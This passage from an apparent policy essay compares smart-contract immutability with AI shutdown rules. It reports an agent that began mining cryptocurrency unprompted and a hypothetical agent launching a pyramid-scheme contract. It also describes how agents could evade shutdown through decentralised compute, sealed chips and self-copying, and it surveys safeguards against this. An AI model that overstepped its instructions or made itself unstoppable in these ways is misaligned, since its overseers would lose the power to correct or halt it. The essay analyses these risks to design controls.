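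### Losses that nobody can repay

The comparison with smart contracts does not extend to deaths, which cannot be reversed. The DAO's investors got their ether back, and many of the victims at Cetus recovered their funds, because a lost coin can be replaced with another of the same kind.

This limits what we can learn from the best blockchain rescues. They are good evidence for giving people a similar power over AI shutdown rules, so that they could restart a system the rule had stopped by mistake. They are poor evidence that people could make up for a rule's failure to stop a catastrophe, because amending the rule afterward could only prevent the next one.

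### When nobody can stop the AI

So far, the comparison has been about shutdown rules that are immutable. An AI system can also use immutable smart contracts, and then immutability protects the AI, or something it has made, from the people trying to stop it.

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that such access creates new kinds of harm. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, but on a blockchain usually nobody can. The mishaps so far have been fairly small. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip somebody $100 in tokens but sent $450,000 worth. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had started mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to.

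Marino and Juels also worry that an agent's smart contracts could outlast it. In their main example, somebody tells an agent to increase its holdings, and it launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract can go on taking money from new victims even if the agent stops running. An AI shutdown rule could likewise stop a model but not the contracts it had already deployed. Allen and colleagues describe a contract that pays a bounty for a crime after an AI model has confirmed that the crime took place. They suggest that AI services check what a contract is for before answering its queries, but admit that somebody could set up a service that doesn't check.

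Other researchers are concerned with agents that nobody can switch off. In *Sovereign Agents* (2026), Hu and Rong use "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly the technology beneath an agent resists intervention. A cloud company can simply delete an ordinary agent. That gets harder if many independent operators supply the computing, and if the agent keeps its keys in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't look inside. Hu and Rong give three examples:

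| System | What people couldn't control | Where they could still intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Spore.fun, where agents create new agents | The agents' keys, money and operation, even for the original developers | No single party could end an agent |
| Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a large cryptocurrency holding | Much of what it did on its own | The social network X could suspend its account |
| Freysa, an agent guarding a prize fund | Its decisions about the fund, except by persuading it | Everything outside the fund |

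Hu and Rong's paper on decentralised AI distinguishes cases where nobody can find the person responsible for an agent from cases where that person is known but can't stop it. They call the second problem the incapacitation gap. Their example is Tornado Cash, whose contracts kept running after Alexey Pertsev was sentenced to more than five years in prison. Supporters of a binding shutdown rule find the same persistence encouraging, but whether it is reassuring depends entirely on what the code does.

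Some claims about unstoppable agents are overstated. Allen and colleagues point out that a cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent pay for things without human approval but doesn't stop an operator from turning off the server. Even a sealed chip's owner can cut its power, but the owner may not know what the chip is running, and the agent may be able to restart elsewhere.

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a fully self-sovereign agent as one that funds itself, moves or copies itself between machines, and adapts, without continuing human involvement. In April they thought none existed yet, largely because agents couldn't reliably earn enough. They cited a 2025 test in which an agent completed 2.5 percent of freelance projects, but that result is already out of date. After the Hugging Face incident, Hyperdimensional wrote that the leading systems may already have the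 necessary abilities.

Both works identify a useful constraint on large models, which need expensive computing for as long as they run. A smart contract needs very little computing, and every node on the network runs it. A contract can therefore hold an agent's money, but the agent's model still depends on chips that somebody owns.

The proposed safeguards make use of this and other points where an agent depends on people:

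- Before release, developers test how an agent would use cryptocurrency, including whether it would launch scams or hide its payments.
- Wallets limit what an agent can spend or require a human signature as well as its own.
- Contracts that agents deploy include a way to stop them.
- Cloud companies and exchanges watch for unusual automated purchases and payments.
- Courts can freeze an agent's money, and people who deploy an agent or profit from it stay liable for harm.

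Marino and Juels propose most of the first four, and Qu and colleagues add the monitoring of computing purchases and the last item. Hyperdimensional would also give every agent a permanent identifier, so that companies could refuse to deal with criminal ones. It opposes banning self-sovereign agents altogether, arguing that a ban would push even harmless ones towards crime. That seems a weak objection to banning their release, as opposed to banning trade with those already loose.

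All of these safeguards have gaps. Marino and Juels note that money launderers still favour some dollar tokens that their issuers can freeze. Agents could also use exchanges in countries with few rules. Whoever can freeze an agent's money holds an override, which somebody could steal or abuse.

The hardware raises a similar problem. FlexHEGs and trusted execution environments both rely on sealed processors that can prove what they are running. A sealed processor can enforce a shutdown rule against a chip's owner or hide an agent from that owner. One chip may be able to do both, provided the rule controls whatever runs in the sealed part.

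The reverse case is a strong reason to keep the power to stop an AI system, but it is weaker evidence on whether anyone should be able to cancel a shutdown. It also counts against combining unchangeable limits with unstoppable agents. Ruan's proposal to put limits on AI agents into immutable contracts would be much more dangerous if the agents were unstoppable too, because nobody could correct a bad limit or turn off an agent that had found a way around it.

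### Which lessons carry over best

The lessons from smart contracts don't all survive these differences equally well. From strongest to weakest, they are roughly as follows:

| Lesson from smart contracts | What changes with AI | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code carries out its authors' mistakes | Danger is harder to define than theft, and there are fewer tests | A way to amend the condition |
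| People who can change a rule become targets | The attackers may include states and the AI itself | Slow, shared control over loosening the rule |
| A reading is unsafe if distorting it costs less than somebody can gain | Nobody can calculate either amount with confidence | Several unrelated measurements |
| A stop function can itself do great damage | Many AI shutdowns are reversible, but more people may depend on the system | Stops that are narrow and easy to undo |
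| Very simple immutable code can last for years | This applies to the power switch but not to the trigger | Fixing only the mechanical parts |
| Delays give people time to respond | A delay still works for amendments, but a fast AI may act before anyone responds | Immediate stops, slow loosening |
| Outsiders can sometimes reverse a loss | They can reverse only some wrongful shutdowns | A power to restart |
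| A government can't easily stop code that has no owner | Chips have owners, while a rogue agent may not | Very little, and it may help the AI more than the rule |

The top two problems depend least on money. A programmer can misstate a condition, and an official can give in to a threat, whatever the rule protects. Letting officials override the rule would help with the first problem but worsen the second. AI makes both problems worse, so the comparison with smart contracts can't settle by itself whether to allow overrides.

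The order in the middle is more debatable. Someone who expects AI systems to act within minutes would rank delays last, because the 27 days that saved The DAO's investors would not help. Delays would rank near the top for someone more worried about companies weakening a rule over several years.
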